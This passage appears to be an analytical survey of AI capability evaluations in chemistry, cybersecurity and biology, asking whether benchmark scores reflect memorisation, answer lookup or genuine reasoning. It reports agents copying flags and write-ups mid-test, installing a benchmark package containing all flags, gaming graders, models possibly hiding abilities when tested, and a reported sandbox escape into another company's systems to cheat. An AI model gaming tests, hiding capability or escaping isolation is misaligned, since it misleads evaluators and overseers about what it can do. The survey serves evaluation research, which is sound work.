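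The most direct evidence comes from *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five leading models on seven problems, such as improving a protein or a catalyst. The models chose which experiments to run next, and the results came from real, existing datasets. One version showed the models the real names and chemical properties, a second kept the properties but replaced the names with generic labels, and a third showed no chemistry.

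More information helped slightly on average. Compared with no chemistry at all, it was worth about one batch of experiments, and the margin of error included zero. Giving the models real names as well as chemical properties added little, which suggests they were using the properties and not recalling the answers. Knowledge sometimes did harm, as when two models kept avoiding the best option for one ingredient. On average, no set-up beat the best ordinary statistical method.

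A test without real names might therefore not understate a model's ability by much when the task is to choose from a fixed list of options. But such choices are a small part of a research project. Knowledge probably matters more when someone has to decide what to make, find a method or work out why the method failed.

Akke and colleagues also found that the models revised their conclusions too readily when given new data, whereas Zhao and colleagues thought models stuck too closely to prior knowledge. Both could be true if models have stronger priors about a classical law than about how a particular mixture of chemicals will behave.

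## Cybersecurity tests: archived challenges, live contests and new flaws

Computer security testers can find problems that are both real and new without inventing a world, because organisers hold hundreds of hacking contests a year and popular software always contains undiscovered flaws. Even so, many of the best-known security tests use old contest puzzles whose solutions are on the web.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

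In a capture-the-flag contest, players solve each challenge by finding and submitting a secret string, the flag. To find it, they attack deliberately weak programs or analyze strange files. The subjects include cryptography, websites, digital forensics and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

These challenges suit AI testing because they need many of the skills of real security work, and a program can mark them by comparing two strings. Two widely used archives are Cybench, with 40 professional-level challenges from four contests, and NYU CTF Bench, with challenges from contests held between 2017 and 2023.

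When a contest ends, players and organisers publish write-ups that explain the solutions step by step and often include the flags. A model may have learned the flag from a write-up, or it may have learned the method and then applied it to the challenge files. The second case is hard to spot because the log shows the model working through the challenge. A correct flag from an archived challenge is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

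### Asking for the flag without the program

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges: 27 from picoCTF (a contest for school students) and 61 from NYU CTF Bench. To look for memorised flags, they gave each model only the description of a challenge and asked for the flag, which a model has almost no chance of working out without the program.

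Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 2 of the 27 picoCTF challenges (7.4%). It gave a partial match, sharing at least four consecutive characters with the real flag, for 25.9%. GPT-5 gave partial matches for 25.9% and OpenAI's coding model Codex for 18.5%, but neither gave an exact flag. On the NYU challenges, no model gave an exact flag, and none gave partial matches for more than 3.3% of them.

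The exact matches are hard to explain without memorization. The partial matches are weaker evidence of it, because flags are often readable phrases related to the challenge, and a model could guess four characters from the description. Opus 4.7 solved 92.6% of the picoCTF challenges when given the program, so the flags it could recite account for only a small part of its score, though remembered methods could account for more of it.

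The team also renamed challenges or reworded their descriptions without changing the programs. Each of three models then retried the challenges it had originally solved, so the baseline for every score in the table is 100%.

| Model | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, reworded | NYU, renamed | NYU, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 96% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Codex | 95% | 95% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 75% |

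The NYU scores fell further than the picoCTF scores, although picoCTF should have dropped most if memorised flags were behind these falls. Luck is a more likely explanation, because each model had one attempt at each challenge and these three had solved only 28% to 48% of the harder NYU set. They would probably have failed some of the challenges they had solved on a second try, even with nothing changed. Without a rerun of the original challenges, it is impossible to tell how much of GPT-5's 30-point fall came from the new names. The test can also fail to detect memorisation, because a model that recognises the program may recall how to solve it, whatever the challenge is called.

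The logs are more informative. Benkraouda and colleagues used them to check which of eight stages of reverse engineering each attempt reached, from identifying the file to submitting the flag. On the NYU challenges, models recognised the program's main algorithm in 76% of successful attempts and 46% of failed ones, so success tended to go with understanding the program. On picoCTF, they recognised it in 77% of successful attempts and 95% of failed ones. Recall could explain this, since a model that remembers the answer might well skip the analysis and still produce the flag, but the team points out that many picoCTF challenges are easy enough to solve without a full analysis.

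### Live contests

An AI model cannot have memorised a write-up of a contest that is still running. For *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents (models that can run tools and act over many steps) in five online contests in 2025. The agents shared one team account. A program between them and the contest tracked each agent's progress separately and submitted only the first correct flag for each challenge. This kept the agents from benefiting from each other's work or crowding the scoreboard.

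Lee and colleagues ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent programs. On average, the models solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of 180 archived ones from NYU CTF Bench. Memory may explain part of the gap, since all three models have training cutoffs later than the archived contests. The live challenges may also have been harder. The researchers found the contests broadly similar in difficulty, based on ratings from CTFtime, a site that tracks them. But those ratings cover whole events rather than individual challenges, and the researchers call their analysis suggestive rather than conclusive.

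Lee and colleagues also tried to measure memory more directly, by telling two of the models not to use any prior knowledge of the archived challenges. With up to three attempts at each challenge, the models' combined successes fell from 49 of 360 (13.6%) to 35 of 360 (9.7%), a relative drop of 29%. They infer that a significant part of the original score probably came from contamination. The evidence is weak, because a difference of 14 successes could be chance and a model can't forget something on instruction. It might also avoid general security knowledge that it was free to use.

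All three models are now old, and AI does far better in live contests today. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, studied recent contests by competing in them, watching others compete and interviewing three experienced players and organisers. They found that AI now reliably solves easy and intermediate challenges in cryptography, web security and attacks on compiled programs. At one event, Insomni'hack, the top team used AI and solved 27 of 30 challenges. The other three were an eight-gigabyte challenge too big for the team's tools, a video game on a physical console, and a task that required manipulating the organisers in person. Because people worked with the AI, it is unclear how many challenges it could have solved alone.

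A model can't have memorised the flags in a live contest, but it may have memorised the methods from write-ups of similar challenges. Macaulay and colleagues observe that the web challenges that still resist AI have no "written-up precursor" for a model to recognise, and that they lose this protection once somebody publishes a write-up.

### Looking the answer up

A model that hasn't memorised an answer may still find it during the test. When Lee and colleagues gave one of their agents a web search tool, its success rate on the archived challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They found 71 attempts to cheat in the logs. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in 8 it used a published write-up. In one case it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags.

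The higher rate means about 62 more successes in 540, so lookup could explain most of the gain. But human players constantly look up techniques and documentation, so searching isn't cheating in itself. In one log, the agent read general tutorials, then analysed the program and found the flag by itself.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards body NIST, searched the logs of its own past evaluations for similar behaviour and published the results in November 2025. It calls looking up answers "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from contamination of the training data. A model can look up answers even to a test published after the model's release, which can't have been in its training data. CAISI uses a separate term, "grader gaming", for when a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

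CAISI had a language model flag suspicious logs, and people then confirmed each successful case. On the 40 Cybench challenges, GPT-5 succeeded three times by finding a flag or walkthrough online, and OpenAI's o3 did so once. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix, while o4-mini passed five tasks by gaming the tests. CVE-Bench requires a model to attack a server through a specified flaw, and the cases there were also grader gaming. On several of its 15 tasks, models achieved the required effect without using the flaw, and five models did this at least once.

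These counts are small, but CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases. It also found that failed attempts were much more common. Each of 14 models tried to guess a Cybench flag from the challenge's wording, and none succeeded. This makes it less likely that Opus 4.7 guessed the two picoCTF flags it produced exactly.

Newer models look up answers far more often. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* on an audit by Cursor, which sells coding tools and trains its own coding model. Cursor used SWE-bench Pro, the programming benchmark that OpenAI had recommended for a time. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting, without knowing which had passed, and judged that the model had retrieved 63% of the successful fixes rather than working them out. The model had found the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and in the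 project's stored history in 9%.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked nearly all web access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point.

If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were lookups, they produced about 55 of its 87 points. Yet it lost only 14 points when it could no longer look anything up, and some of that drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the web. So it could apparently have fixed most of the bugs whose answers it looked up by itself. Counting lookups in the logs can therefore make a model seem much less able than it is. Rerunning the test with lookups blocked is a better measure of what it can do alone.

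Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since it competes with some of the companies whose models it tested and prefers its own private benchmark. But it reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. Jain adds that the size of the drops depends on the instructions, and that models tried to cheat more often when told to work without stopping.

Blocking the web also makes a test less realistic. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its coding tests now run fully offline, but models taking its security tests can install software and visit approved sites, because CAISI had seen them use the web for good reasons such as reading documentation. CAISI also rewrote its instructions. The old ones had never told models not to look up Cybench walkthroughs, so some of the "cheating" broke no stated rule.

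Isolation can also fail. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into another company's systems and obtained information there that helped them cheat.

### Tests on patched flaws

Other tests replace puzzles with real flaws that programmers have since patched in widely used software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 such flaws from 188 projects, and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

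| Test | What the model receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | The unpatched code and a description of the flaw | An input that triggers the flaw |
| ExploitGym | The unpatched code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | An attack that runs unauthorised code |
| ExploitBench | The unpatched code, a description and the patch | As many as possible of 16 steps towards full control |

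In all three, someone has already found the flaw. The model starts with the information that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, which someone searching for an unknown flaw wouldn't have. In CyberGym, GPT-4.1 triggered about 9% of the flaws when given their descriptions and 3.5% without them.

CyberGym checked for contamination by comparing each model's success rate on flaws disclosed before and after its knowledge cutoff. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, triggered 7.7% of the older flaws and 8.0% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1 triggered 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones. None of the four models tested showed a statistically significant difference, but there were only 88 to 142 newer flaws per model, so the comparison could have missed even a large effect. The best models scored around 20% on the benchmark in 2025. By June 2026, Epoch AI considered it essentially saturated.

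In ExploitGym, a model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a newly generated secret string, which it can't have memorised. A second AI system reads the log to check that the model used the intended flaw and didn't reproduce a known public attack. With two hours per task and standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15. When the models retried the tasks they had solved, this time with standard defences switched on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

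Complete solutions to these tasks are not widely available, which reduces the risk of contamination. In one case, GPT-5.4 built a working attack from a flaw first reported in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, but the attack failed when the defences were on.

ExploitBench discusses recall most directly. Mythos Preview reached full control on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did so in the main set-up, though GPT-5.5 managed it once with OpenAI's own agent program. Write-ups of these flaws are public, so a model could have copied an attack from its training data. To guard against this, the grader runs each attack three times and changes key values at random between runs. It gave no credit to 429 attacks that relied on fixed values. This stops crude copying, but a model that recalled a well-made public attack could still pass.

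Lee and Brumley also read some of the logs and saw "technique-level recall". The models remembered patterns of flaws and general ways to build an attack, then adapted them to the flaw in question, as a human specialist would. This describes recombination well. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

In one case the model may have gone further. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, quote Lee on a plan of attack that Lee and another expert had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. According to Lee, Mythos Preview carried it out without any public information on the technique. The idea was within human reach, but the model can't have read the experts' conversation. The individual parts of the plan may all have been familiar, though.

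### Flaws that nobody had reported

Tests on patched flaws sometimes turn up new ones by accident. In CyberGym, some of the inputs meant to trigger an old flaw also crashed the latest version of the program. The team traced these crashes to nine previously unknown flaws, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. The team then used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to search 431 projects without any description of what to look for. GPT-4.1 found 7 unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that both models found. Together with the earlier nine, this made 34. Both models are now well behind the best, but they could still find flaws that no training document described.

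In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview retrieved another 69 secret strings, and GPT-5.5 another 90, through flaws other than the ones they had been given. Often the model found a more useful flaw nearby, and sometimes it abandoned the supplied flaw as a dead end and searched for a new one. These successes are much weaker evidence of discovery than the 34 flaws from CyberGym, because the software is old and, as Wang and colleagues note, the models may already have known about other flaws in those versions.

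Testing models on flaws reported after their knowledge cutoffs can help with this problem. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Real attackers had exploited all 12, and the reports came out after every tested model's cutoff. The models had to find the flaws themselves. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 in simulation, with up to eight attempts at each. The sample is small, and because every contract had a flaw that somebody had already exploited, the test is still easier than searching software that may have none. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger test that also includes finding the flaws, with 920 flaws from 139 projects.

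Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026 and reached different conclusions about exploiting flaws and finding them. On a combined index of about 15 benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build attacks, the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, which Epoch AI called a clear advance.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

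Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a code library that people had already checked very thoroughly, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that AI models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, and that its advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious than in finding flaws.

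### New flaws of familiar types

A model can't recall or look up a flaw that nobody knew about. Finding one therefore counts as novel reasoning, though the model may not have gone far beyond what it had learned.

Many software flaws belong to types that textbooks have described for decades, such as writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it. A model that knows one of these types can check each place in an unfamiliar program where it might occur. Finding such a flaw, even one nobody has reported, means applying a known method to a new case. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of flaw.

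Some tests would give a model no credit for finding a new type of flaw. CyberGym, for example, counts a success only when a checking tool reports an error, and the tool detects only certain known kinds, mainly those involving memory.

A familiar type of flaw can still be very hard to find. Some flaws survived for years in CyberGym's projects, which typically have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, even though Google's automated testing service checks them continuously. As with known weapons, originality matters little to an attacker, because a new flaw of an old type can do as much damage as one of a new type.

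There is stronger evidence in cryptography for the discovery of unfamiliar types of flaw. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics rather than in programming errors. The companies had already told the US government. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies are restricting access to the research.

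Earlier in the year, Macaulay and colleagues wrote that AI models still failed the hardest cryptography challenges because they recombine patterns from their training data and can't produce new mathematical logic. The December findings make the claim about failure look out of date, but they can't settle whether the explanation is right while the companies withhold their methods. Experts can trace which steps in a published mathematical proof came from earlier work. Outsiders can't yet do this for the new weaknesses, so they don't know whether the models combined known methods in an unexpected way or devised a new one, or how much the researchers contributed.

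## Biology tests: published methods, unpublished data and expert judgement

Security testers can run a model's attack to see whether it works. Checking a biological plan is much harder, because somebody would have to carry it out in a laboratory, and nobody should do that with the most dangerous plans. Biology testers therefore rely on answer keys, marking schemes and specialists' opinions. The scientific literature could help more with some tests than others, since some ask about well-documented methods and others use measurements that a company has never published.

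### Questions about laboratory work

SecureBio wanted the answers to the troubleshooting questions in the Virology Capabilities Test to be impossible to find online. Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge that researchers pick up at work and seldom write down. According to Ho and Berg, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, with internet access.

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Mythos Preview 57.4%. Later models have hardly improved on Mythos Preview's score. In September, Anthropic updated the software that runs the test and retested some older models. Mythos 5's score rose from 56% to 59% and Opus 5's fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these changes meaningful, so a gap of three or four points between two models probably isn't meaningful either.

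Ho and Berg thought this test was much more informative about risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, a broad benchmark of biology research skills. In one part of LAB-Bench, models have to find errors that the test writers put into published protocols. A real attacker could open the correct protocol, so it is unclear what danger this part measures.

Even so, Ho and Berg are reluctant to infer from any multiple-choice test that a model would help someone in practice. Like Righetti, they trust low scores more than high ones. It is more plausible that a model could help an amateur if it beats experts on such difficult practical questions. But a written question can test tacit knowledge only if somebody has put it into words. It can't test whether a person would notice the problem at the bench, describe it properly to the model and carry out the advice.

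SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* makes similar concessions about biology tests in general. It lists leaked answers and pattern-spotting among the reasons that scores can be too high. It adds that scores can also be too low, because a determined user may get more out of a model than a standard test does, and because a model may hide its abilities if it detects that it is being tested.

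### Tasks with and without a published method

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), SecureBio's newer benchmark, gives models practical tasks and the software to do them. It tested eight models on two tasks with well-documented methods: designing DNA fragments that fit together and writing a program for a laboratory robot. Another DNA-design task has no published method, and the team withheld its instructions from the paper.

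Each model attempted each task ten times. The human experts had a doctorate in biology or equivalent experience, as well as at least two years of Python programming, and could spend up to five hours on each task. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The table covers the four models that rarely or never refused.

| Test-taker | DNA fragments | Laboratory robot | Task with no published method |
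|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Human experts, average | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

All four models did worst, or joint worst, on the task with no published method. Liu and colleagues infer that models have a strong grasp of established methods but are "weaker at making conceptual leaps". SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* gives the same explanation.

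The explanation is plausible, but the comparison with people supports it less clearly. Gemini 3.1 Pro did at least as well as every human expert on the unpublished task. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 ranked at least as high among the experts on that task as on DNA fragments. Only Sonnet 4 dropped sharply, from the 92nd percentile to the 54th. The task may be harder for everyone, whether or not a method has been published.

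The human scores are only a rough guide, because every task required programming and some experts lost marks through coding errors. Four of the eight models also have no usable score on the unpublished task, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time and Claude Opus 4 refused it more than 90% of the time.

The marking may also be unreliable. AI companies use the ABC-Bench tasks in their own safety tests, but Anthropic plans to drop its version of the unpublished task because it believes the automatic marking may reject some approaches that would work and pass some that wouldn't. A weak score on this task is therefore not firm evidence that a model can't reason beyond the literature.

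### Writing out a published procedure

A model can also fail when the literature does contain the answer. For its April 2026 tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours each to write a complete laboratory procedure for working with a virus. The procedure is difficult but has been published, and none of the participants had expertise in biological weapons or in defending against them. Graders used a 96-point marking scheme that included 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

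| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| People using Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| People using Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People using Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

People using Mythos Preview also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete procedure. The best results with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. Anthropic would have called the outcome notable if the people using Mythos Preview had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

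The groups are small, and some of the differences may be due to chance or the conditions. The people using Opus 4.5 did better than those using Opus 4.6, a newer model. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview groups had three.

Mythos Preview did about as well alone as it did with a biologist. Its five solo attempts ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the people who used it. A PhD in biology seems to have added little on this task, perhaps because the procedure was outside the participants' specialities.

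The task required no original ideas, so a lack of them can't explain these failures. The model could draw on its memory and search the web, but it still made errors that would have ruined the work. Published accounts of a method often leave out details that specialists take for granted, which might explain some of the errors. Whatever the cause, a model that can find a published method may still be unable to write it out correctly. Anthropic adds that even a perfect written procedure would be hard to carry out.

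Two older tests, in which a model plans a long process for obtaining a virus without human help, show how much a score can depend on the marking scheme. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94. In June, its successor Mythos 5 scored lower, at 0.77 and 0.91, partly because it wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn marks. Anthropic did not think the model had become less capable.

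### What the specialists found

More than a dozen specialists tried to get dangerous help from Mythos Preview across the whole course of a weapons project. They rated how much the model helped on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts rated it 3, and nobody rated it 4.

Anthropic considers a median expert rating of 2 a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability, which concerns known weapons. For CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, it looks for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and at least three of them. Because a 4 is reserved for rare insights, these ratings come closest to directly measuring whether a model goes beyond what is already known.

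The specialists said the model could do weeks of reading across several fields in one session. They found it good at summarising the literature and producing many ideas quickly, but it did not consistently offer new insights. It tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and it presented guesses as confidently as established facts. It also built on bad ideas without pointing out their problems.

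Several of the experts independently observed that the model helped users most in the areas they knew least about. One cautioned that this might be partly an illusion, because people are worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field. If so, specialists may rate the model too highly outside their own subject.

In another trial, ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological event with Mythos Preview's help. Outside experts found no plan that was both substantially helped by the model and likely to succeed. When some participants proposed ideas that couldn't work, the model elaborated on them instead of challenging them. This shows poor judgement more than a lack of inventiveness, but an attacker who followed such a plan would still fail.

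Mythos 5 impressed the specialists more. Anthropic reports that it gave several of them work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. Anthropic says the model "reliably recombined and extended published knowledge" but rarely produced an approach that reviewers considered genuinely novel. When it went beyond the literature, people needed their own expertise to tell its promising ideas from speculation.

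The chemistry specialists noticed that Mythos 5 gave figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them from known values or made them up. They could find out which only by recalculating each figure. So even an expert who reads an answer closely may be unable to tell recall from reasoning or invention.

Mythos 5.1 had a similar problem in September. According to Anthropic, it almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, and only someone who knew the field would notice. Specialists and generalists also found that it kept arriving at the same design however they prompted it. This suggests the model had a narrow range of ideas, though not that it had memorised that design.

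Biology specialists again gave a median rating of 2. Of the three chemistry specialists, two gave Mythos 5.1 a 3 and the other gave it a 0. With so few raters, one unusual session can change the overall impression. The specialists used an earlier version without the usual safety training, and Anthropic suspects its weaknesses were somewhat worse than those of the finished model.

### Designing RNA from unpublished measurements

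Anthropic ran a test with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies. The task's data and goal have never been public, so a model cannot have seen the answers. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

The test-taker receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an experiment. They aren't told what the experiment measured or where the sequences came from. They have to use these examples to build a statistical model that predicts the numbers for other sequences, and then use the model to design new sequences whose numbers should be as high as possible.

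The people had two to three hours. According to Anthropic, each AI model had a graphics processor, standard scientific software, an allowance of one million tokens and two hours for running tools. Each model made eight separate attempts.

Dyno scored each attempt in two ways. The prediction score compares the order of the predictions with the true order, using Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, this is

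$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of sequences and $d_i$ is the difference between the predicted and true rank of sequence $i$. With five sequences in the right order except for two neighbours that have changed places, the sum of the squared differences is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.9. A perfect order gives 1, and a completely reversed order gives −1.

The design score is the true value of the best new sequence the test-taker proposed, so one excellent design produces a high score even if the others are poor.

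Mythos Preview's average over eight attempts was above the 75th percentile of human participants on both scores, and above the 90th on prediction, but it did not reach the best human's score on either. Anthropic concluded that the model could match top performers in the American job market on a task of this length.

Success on this test is good evidence that the AI can solve a new problem, because it can't have recalled the numbers or looked them up. But fitting a statistical model to sequences and then searching for a better sequence is a standard approach, so the test mostly measures how well the AI applies it to unfamiliar data. The test also reveals little about biological knowledge, since nobody tells the test-taker what the sequences do. A strong programmer with a good grasp of statistics might score well without knowing much about RNA.

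Later models have come closer to the best human. Anthropic reported in June that one of Mythos 5's eight attempts beat that person on design, and in September that one of Mythos 5.1's attempts did so on prediction. Anthropic does not report that either model's average beat the best human's score. A single attempt is easier to overrate than an average, because a model that tries eight times has eight chances of a lucky result. In real work, someone would have to test the designs to find out which one was good.

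Anthropic also ran a version in which each model could read eight earlier reports by Mythos Preview, with their scores, and try to improve on them. The models had two million tokens and 24 hours for running tools. Mythos 5 improved on most measures, and Mythos 5.1 on all of them. This setup is closer to how research works, since scientists learn from earlier attempts. But the models had both more time and more information, so it is unclear which helped.

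### Unpublished data on a familiar subject

Dyno's other task lets a model use prior knowledge of biology. It concerns adeno-associated viruses, which don't cause disease and which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Dyno altered the protein shell of one such virus in 1,000 ways and did not publish the results. For each altered version, the model must estimate the probability that the shell will still assemble correctly.

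The models had no internet access and no correct answers to learn from. They submitted their predictions once, so they couldn't improve them by trial and error. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen shell that assembles than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

Anthropic varied the help the models received. The models worked from their own knowledge alone, with ESM-2 (an existing AI model trained on proteins), or with public data they could use to train their own protein model. Some of this data came from a different type of the virus and could mislead a model that relied on it.

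All the models from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards beat a simple use of ESM-2, but they differed more clearly when given the misleading data. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and, to a lesser extent, Mythos Preview did worse with it than without it. Mythos 5's scores stayed about the same, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement.

That seems a fair reading, because a model that relied on every relevant-looking dataset would have been misled. The answers are unpublished but the subject is well known, so the task separates knowledge of the field from memory of the test. A high score can still depend heavily on recalled facts about these viruses. For judging risk, unpublished answers on a well-known subject may be more useful than a test built on invented facts.

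There is no human score for comparison, and predicting whether a shell assembles is much simpler than predicting how a whole virus behaves. Anthropic calls both of Dyno's tasks necessary but insufficient early signs that a model could design new biological sequences.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November, lists scores for a further design task, in which a model has 24 hours to design proteins from scratch that attach to a target. Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. The page does not say what these percentages measure or whether anybody made the proteins. A protein that a computer predicts will attach may not do so in a test tube, so the scores alone don't show that the designs work.

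The rest of this evidence has the same gap. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it could not test Mythos 5's biological designs in a laboratory, so it didn't know whether they would work.

### Generalists against specialists

If a model can replace rare experts, generalists who use it should do as well as specialists who use it. Anthropic tested this in June with a harmless version of the problem. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a person skilled at using AI models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, and the other three were general microbiologists.

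Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic called this the strongest evidence for CB-2 from any single evaluation, and concluded that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The exercise compared specialist and generalist biologists who all had the model, so it can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. With only three pairs in each group, one talented generalist or one tired specialist could also change the result.

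When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1, two specialist pairs narrowly beat three generalist pairs. The graders still couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist pair outscored one of the specialist pairs on every measure. According to Anthropic, the specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical details. For example, they saw that several of the plant's resistance genes could interfere with one another, which the model had not pointed out.

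Together, the two exercises suggest that the model narrows the gap between generalists and specialists, but they are too small to show whether it closes the gap. Seven of the nine participants asked in September said that the task would have been impossible without the model, but no other group tried the same task without it.

In November, Anthropic ran exercises with Mythos 5.2 on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and on rare earths. Mowshowitz quotes the main results. The best report came from a team with expertise in bacteriophages, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. These estimates can't be compared with the June figures of 40 to 95 days, because the tasks were different.

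Mythos 5.2 also overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited papers that were only loosely relevant. But Anthropic found it highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data. The specialists had seen much the same strengths and weaknesses in Mythos Preview seven months earlier.

Somebody may eventually find a way around the weaknesses these models share, and Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect the resulting jump in performance in advance. This doubt is reasonable because the verdict depends heavily on the models' flaws in judgement. Better instructions, or a second model that checks the first one's work, might remove some of those flaws without making the underlying model more capable.

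### Too few experts and perhaps too little computing

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably falls short of CB-2, but they were less happy with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of specialists, and the reviewers thought there might have been fewer than ten. They wanted Anthropic to recruit more specialists, develop new automated tests and let an independent group check its conclusions about biology.

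The reviewers also suspected that the RNA task understated what the model could do. They estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. At Anthropic's list prices for Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, one million tokens would cost at most $50. Two or three hours of a specialist's time would cost several times as much.

Comparing costs is a rough way to compare effort, because a model can write and run programs far faster than a person. But many models do better on hard problems when they can think for longer, and the scores were not yet at their limit. The version with two million tokens doesn't show whether a larger token allowance alone raises scores, because the models in it could also read earlier attempts. A more informative experiment would change only the allowance.

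Anthropic has a reason to discount high scores too. In June, it argued that models usually do worse in real work than on clearly defined tests, and that getting the best science out of them takes expertise in both science and AI. A novice might get much less from the same model, but CB-2 is about well-funded teams, which could hire people with both kinds of expertise.

### Hands-on skill

Nearly all of these tests end with an answer, a plan or a computer file. SecureBio did run one model's programs on a real laboratory robot, and all three runs worked, but a person set up the equipment. None of the tests measures whether somebody with a model's help could do the physical work.

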